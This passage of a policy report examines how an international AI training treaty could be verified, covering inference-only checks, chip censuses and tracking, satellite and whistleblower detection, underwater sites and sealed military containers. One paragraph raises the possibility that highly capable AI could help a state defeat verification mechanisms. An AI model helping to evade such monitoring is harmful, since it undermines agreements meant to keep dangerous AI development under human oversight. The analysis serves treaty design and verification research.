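| Spread of knowledge (3) | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research; preventing its spread; securing algorithms and data | Company security is unlikely to stop a state; a valuable secret may be a single short idea |

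Physical evidence of new methods is weak because they often start small. About half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, too few for inspectors to find reliably. Confirming that an idea works at scale takes far more compute, and results from Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this step matters most for the largest gains. Reviewing the code of training runs on monitored clusters is therefore among the more promising verification mechanisms. It could stop a secret team from using a new idea on the largest clusters, though it would not stop the team from having the idea.

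The supply of researchers also limits AI development. The paper estimates that only tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, which makes whistleblowers and intelligence work the best means of finding a secret project. It also estimates that a ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, mostly because people and investors tend to avoid illegal work. The paper calls this figure speculative, and it may not hold for a government project whose staff believe they are serving their country. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a violator would need only compute.

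### Capability from running a model

Even a perfectly enforced limit on training would miss capability that comes from using more compute at inference. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could derail governance based on training thresholds, because the compute used to train a model would no longer indicate what the model can do.

The consequences depend on when developers use the extra inference. If they use it when the finished model answers a question, the strongest performance is expensive every time. Fewer people can afford it, and stolen or published model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are less useful to anyone without many chips. If developers use it during training, they can have a model use a lot of compute to produce high-quality answers, then train the next model on those answers. Ord suggests that repeating this process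 could become a form of recursive self-improvement.

Measures of pre-training can miss large gains in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3, which reasons at length before it answers. The two had about the same pre-training loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributes it to reasoning models.

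The draft treaty's cap on post-training covers reinforcement learning, but this training is hard to detect. It consists largely of generating outputs and scoring them, so much of the time the chips are doing what they would do for ordinary users. A state that uses weights already released to the public needs no new training.

Heavy inference still needs many chips. An owner who uses ten times as much compute on each answer gets a tenth as many answers from the same hardware, so limiting a state's hidden chips also limits what it can do with a powerful model. How much protection this gives depends on what the state wants to use the model for. Replacing a large part of a workforce would take many chips, but research may not. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns that monitoring inference would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster.

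### Checking that chips only do inference

Of the three main reports, the one by Wasil and colleagues leaves inference to future work and does not analyze algorithmic progress. Harack and colleagues assume that progress will be rapid and propose rules for deploying AI as well as developing it, so their scheme would still apply to a dangerous model trained with less compute than the threshold. Scher and Thiergart focus on pre-training but describe several checks that would make it hard to train models in a data center while still letting it serve users.

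One option is to limit the bandwidth between groups of chips, since text normally takes up far less data than training updates. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that a server rack with about 100 H100-equivalents receives some 20 kilobytes of text per second, so a cap of 100 kilobytes per second would hardly affect ordinary use. Under that cap, sending the gradients from one training step of DeepSeek-R1 would take five months. Scher and Thiergart consider such limits relatively promising because inspectors could impose them with small changes to existing technology and without seeing any code. Sarbakysh and Moskvin have built a prototype. However, low-communication training makes the limits less effective, and reinforcement learning weakens them further because so much of it is inference.

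Verifiers could also recompute a sample of outputs. The operator would declare which model it is running, devices on the cables would record the inputs and outputs, and verifiers would rerun some of the inputs on the declared model and compare the outputs. The match is never perfect, because small differences in hardware and timing can change a model's output. Prototypes leave about 1 percent of the traffic unexplained, and *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that this would have to fall below 0.01 percent to block training reliably.

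The same analysis considers two further checks. Verifiers could have the chips' memory erased every few minutes to keep a secret model from building up there, or they could show that declared work accounts for more than 95 percent of a data center's computation or memory. Meeting any one of these three standards would probably delay prohibited training by at least a year with today's algorithms. Nobody was known to have met any of them when the analysis first appeared, but its author later judged that recomputing outputs and accounting for memory were probably workable at short notice.

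These checks cover only chips that inspectors can reach, so a state must also be prevented from copying a powerful model to other chips. Scher and Thiergart propose security strong enough to keep model weights from leaving a data center, along with close monitoring of the center. This could work for future models that only a few organizations hold. It can't protect weights that anyone can already download, and it would require a state that wants to cheat to let other states verify the security of its most valuable models.

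Scher and Thiergart also warn that highly capable AI could defeat verification mechanisms designed now. Such systems might help a state make chips outside the monitored supply chain, or invent training methods that need so little communication that bandwidth limits no longer matter. One proposed safeguard is building AI systems that refuse to help violate international agreements. Scher and Thiergart think this is probably feasible for 2024 systems with a few years of work, but for much more capable systems it may be as hard as the general problem of making AI do what people intend. Verification would therefore be easier to establish before such systems exist than after.

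## Could a state keep AI chips hidden from inspectors?

A state could probably hide enough chips to break the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, because about 80 H100s can do that much training in a year. Hiding 100,000 chips would be much harder. Between these extremes, how many chips a state could hide depends mainly on how well governments track new chips and on what happened to the millions sold before any tracking began.

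### The burden of proof

Inspectors can visit a declared data center and count its chips, but they cannot visit every building that might contain undeclared ones. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof, because showing that something exists is often easy, while ruling it out can take a great deal of evidence. Even an honest state cannot prove that it has no secret data centers.

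If verifiers know how many AI chips exist and have accounted for most of them, a secret project can use at most the remainder. But if a state makes chips in secret, the verifiers' total will be too low. Harack and colleagues reply that money and engineers are also limited, so whatever a country uses for known chip production is unavailable for secret production. This gives at best a rough estimate of how many chips a state could make in secret. Advanced chips are also hard to make, which is more reassuring. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a secret factory could not produce frontier AI chips today and probably could not for some years. If training keeps getting cheaper, though, simpler chips from smaller factories could eventually be enough for a secret project.

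Koopmanschap and Barten divide treaty enforcement into three tasks: stopping the owners of monitored chips from misusing them, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that are somewhere else. They expect the third task to become impossible first as the compute needed for a violation falls. Inspectors can monitor chips individually even if a violation takes only a few, and chip factories remain few and conspicuous. But a smaller hidden site has fewer distinguishing features, and more buildings could contain it.

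### How complete must a census be?

Koopmanschap and Barten's world total of 20.2 million chips comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset built from company disclosures and analysts' estimates. The dataset traces 15.7 million of the chips to particular companies and attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these as well, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for.

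These figures probably refer to H100-equivalents, the unit in which Epoch AI reports ownership, and not to the physical chips that inspectors have to count. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. The total is also out of date, because the ownership data end in 2025. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) estimates that total compute grows 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, the stock would exceed 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

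Even with the older total, a small error leaves room for a large violation. Suppose that inspectors miss one chip in a thousand, or about 20,000 H100s, and that a state runs all of them for a year (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) at 40 percent utilization:

20,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP

This is 250 times the draft treaty's limit. The same calculation in reverse gives the accuracy that a census would need.

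| Limit on a training run (FLOP) | H100s that could reach it in a year | Share of 20.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 80 | 1 in 250,000 |
| 10^25 | 800 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 10^26 | 8,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 10^27 | 80,000 | 1 in 250 |

The treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Inspectors could conceivably find all but one chip in 250, though it would be demanding, but finding all but one in 250,000 is not realistic when companies have bought and resold chips by the million.

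The table assumes that one state holds all the missing chips. If they belong to thousands of owners in many countries, most of them are no threat, and inspectors need an accurate count only for each suspected state. If China had the 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributes to it, 20,000 hidden chips would be almost 2 percent of its stock, which inspectors would be more likely to notice. However, a state that trained in the faster 8-bit format would need only half as many chips.

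Harack and colleagues imagine a perfect verification system that covers 80 percent of a state's hardware, and ask how worried its rivals should be about the rest. They say this depends on the political reasons for the agreement. For a limit on training runs, the answer depends mostly on how much computation the uncovered hardware could do. Twenty percent of 1.12 million H100s could perform about 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, which is above the threshold of every ban in the table.

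### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers. Fewer than 20 plants fabricate the chips, while roughly 500 data centers worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, and a secret site with 5,000 H100s would need less power than that. When they wrote in 2024, more than 80 percent of the electricity that data centers used went to work other than AI. Inspectors who visited every large data center would therefore find mostly ordinary servers, some of them running classified government networks, and would still miss small AI sites. Small sites are also becoming more capable, because the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6 times each year. After three years, a new site needs only a quarter of the power for the same computation.

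Tracking would begin with a registry that records who owns each chip and where it is. Inspectors would follow every new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a declared data center, a process called chain of custody. There they would check a random sample of chips against the registry and install cameras to show that none leave. This would require extensive access for foreign inspectors but no new technology. Moving chips into fewer data centers would reduce the work, and owners could still use their chips remotely.

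Chips could also help verify their own location. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures the delay. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Measurements from several servers narrow down the chip's location.

The key is the weak point because anyone who extracts it can make another device reply in the chip's place. The H100 already has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by the most capable states. They estimate that more secure chips would take at least two years to develop. A separate secure processor, sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with an existing chip, might take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install.

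### Chips already sold

Inspectors can install these enclosures only on chips they have found. To find chips already sold, inspectors would depend on owners' declarations, intelligence and whistleblowers, which Scher and Thiergart consider less reliable than controls at the factory. Manufacturers' sales records would help, but a record of the first buyer does not show where a chip is after several resales.

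Old chips are also hard to monitor. Wasil and colleagues list them among the ways to evade customs monitoring, which cannot catch chips that entered the country before it began. Many also lack the security features that remote checks require. Koopmanschap and Barten are confident that states can control monitored chips, but they limit this claim to specialized AI chips and exclude older and general-purpose ones. If energy efficiency keeps improving 1.6-fold a year, five-year-old chips will need about ten times as much electricity as new ones for the same work. This would make a large secret site more expensive and easier to notice, but would hardly matter for a training run just above the draft treaty's limit.

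Smuggling adds to the stock of unrecorded chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that on 3 December Huang publicly acknowledged for the first time, after long denying it, that smugglers have taken Nvidia's chips to China in violation of American export controls. Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore. Huang testified that he learned in 2024 of a government investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and that Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centers. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sell list in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

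Huang also told the senators that Nvidia cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain. If the manufacturer loses track of its chips under today's export controls, a treaty cannot rely on the manufacturer's records alone. Unlike Nvidia, treaty inspectors could demand access to the buyers' data centers. But a state that has already obtained smuggled chips would join the treaty with a stock that appears in no export record, and it would have to admit where the chips came from in order to declare them.

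A registry of locations would also miss remote use. In his opening statement, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers use American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A chip can be at its registered location while a developer in another country trains a model on it. Inspectors would therefore need to know who uses each declared chip as well as who owns it.

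### Looking for hidden sites

If tracking misses some chips, verifiers have to find the building that houses them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. This threshold comes from a single open-source analysis, in which an image classifier found every site above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But 10,000 H100s could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, so satellites alone could enforce only the highest of the limits in the table.

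Electricity records have similar limits. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough power for about 100 H100s. Millions of other businesses use comparable amounts. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state actively concealing a site could hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100s there, although they expect that hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

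*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) treats satellite images as a supplement to six more robust layers of verification. Three layers are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. These can expose a hidden chip only if someone installed them before the chip disappeared. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence, and could reveal a site that no inspector has visited.

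Whistleblower programs have precedents and need no new technology, but they work best against large projects. If, for illustration, each insider had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be 87 percent with 200 insiders but under 10 percent with 10. A government would also choose loyal staff and could punish informers, so Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblowing as unclear. Interviews may catch people in contradictions, but they fail if the participants lie well. Baker and colleagues consider operations using thousands of chips for several months, so their case for verification methods that rely on personnel does not extend to a secret run on 80 chips.

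Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the suspected state's consent, but other countries may find it hard to check. Harack and colleagues note that a government may also keep quiet about another state's violation, because the evidence could expose its sources. This limits challenge inspections, since a government must know which site to name when it requests one and may have to reveal how it knows to persuade others. An inspection that finds nothing clears only the site inspected.

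The suspected state might also refuse the visit. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal as presumptive evidence of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. But a state may have other reasons to refuse. According to Harack and colleagues, Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared they would expose the security apparatus that protected his regime. A treaty can make refusal itself a violation, so that nobody has to guess at the motive.

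### Data centers under the sea

Underwater data centers are a useful test of these methods because they would be out of sight of satellites and far from ordinary inspectors. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could use one for a secret training run with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and concludes that it could, but only at great expense and with long delays.

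Power and cooling would be manageable for a large AI cluster hidden underwater. Repairs would be the main obstacle, because technicians normally have to fix a large cluster by hand throughout a training run. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Companies that operate underwater data centers today generally have to raise the whole capsule to the surface to repair a failed server.

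Verifiers would have trouble detecting an underwater data center once it was operating. Its heat would probably not show at the surface except in shallow, calm water. Underwater microphones would work slightly better, but they would have to be fairly close, and the sound could be hard to distinguish from that of other electrical equipment. Construction would be much easier to detect, because few shipyards can build the pressure vessels, only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and satellites can monitor both. Maintenance would probably give verifiers more chances to detect the site, which would matter if the state had finished building it before the treaty took effect.

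Teague and colleagues therefore consider underwater sites less likely than underground sites or data centers disguised as ordinary industrial buildings. This is only mildly reassuring, since the alternatives are easier to build and maintain. They add that sites on land may be easier to detect once they are running. Their findings on construction also support the case for supply-chain monitoring, because a state has to obtain specialized equipment before it can build a secret site.

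### Military chips

Some states will refuse to disclose where certain chips are even if they intend to comply with the treaty. If a military depends on AI, an adversary could use a list of its data centers to choose targets. This concern would make inspections at sensitive military facilities much harder to negotiate, so Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centers there. States that already have military chips in secret locations would need another arrangement.

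Harack and colleagues propose a way to monitor chips without knowing where they are. Engineers from both sides would inspect a small data center built into a standard shipping container, then seal it with equipment that detects tampering. The owner could then move the container anywhere. The container would keep sending evidence that its seal was intact and that its chips were being used within the rules. This evidence would travel through a network that the owner controls and can use to obscure the container's location. If contact stopped for longer than an agreed time, the owner would have to bring the container back for inspection.

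Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative. The monitoring data might accidentally reveal where the containers are, and every repair could require returning a container to the inspection facility. Militaries might also refuse to provide detailed records of what their chips compute, even in encrypted form. One compromise would allow the containers to run models but not train them, and keep major training in large data centers at known locations. Rivals could then monitor the development of new models while each military kept the locations of its working systems secret.

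The proposal covers only the containers that a military submits for inspection. Verifiers would still need a nearly complete count of the country's chips to find out whether the military has other containers.
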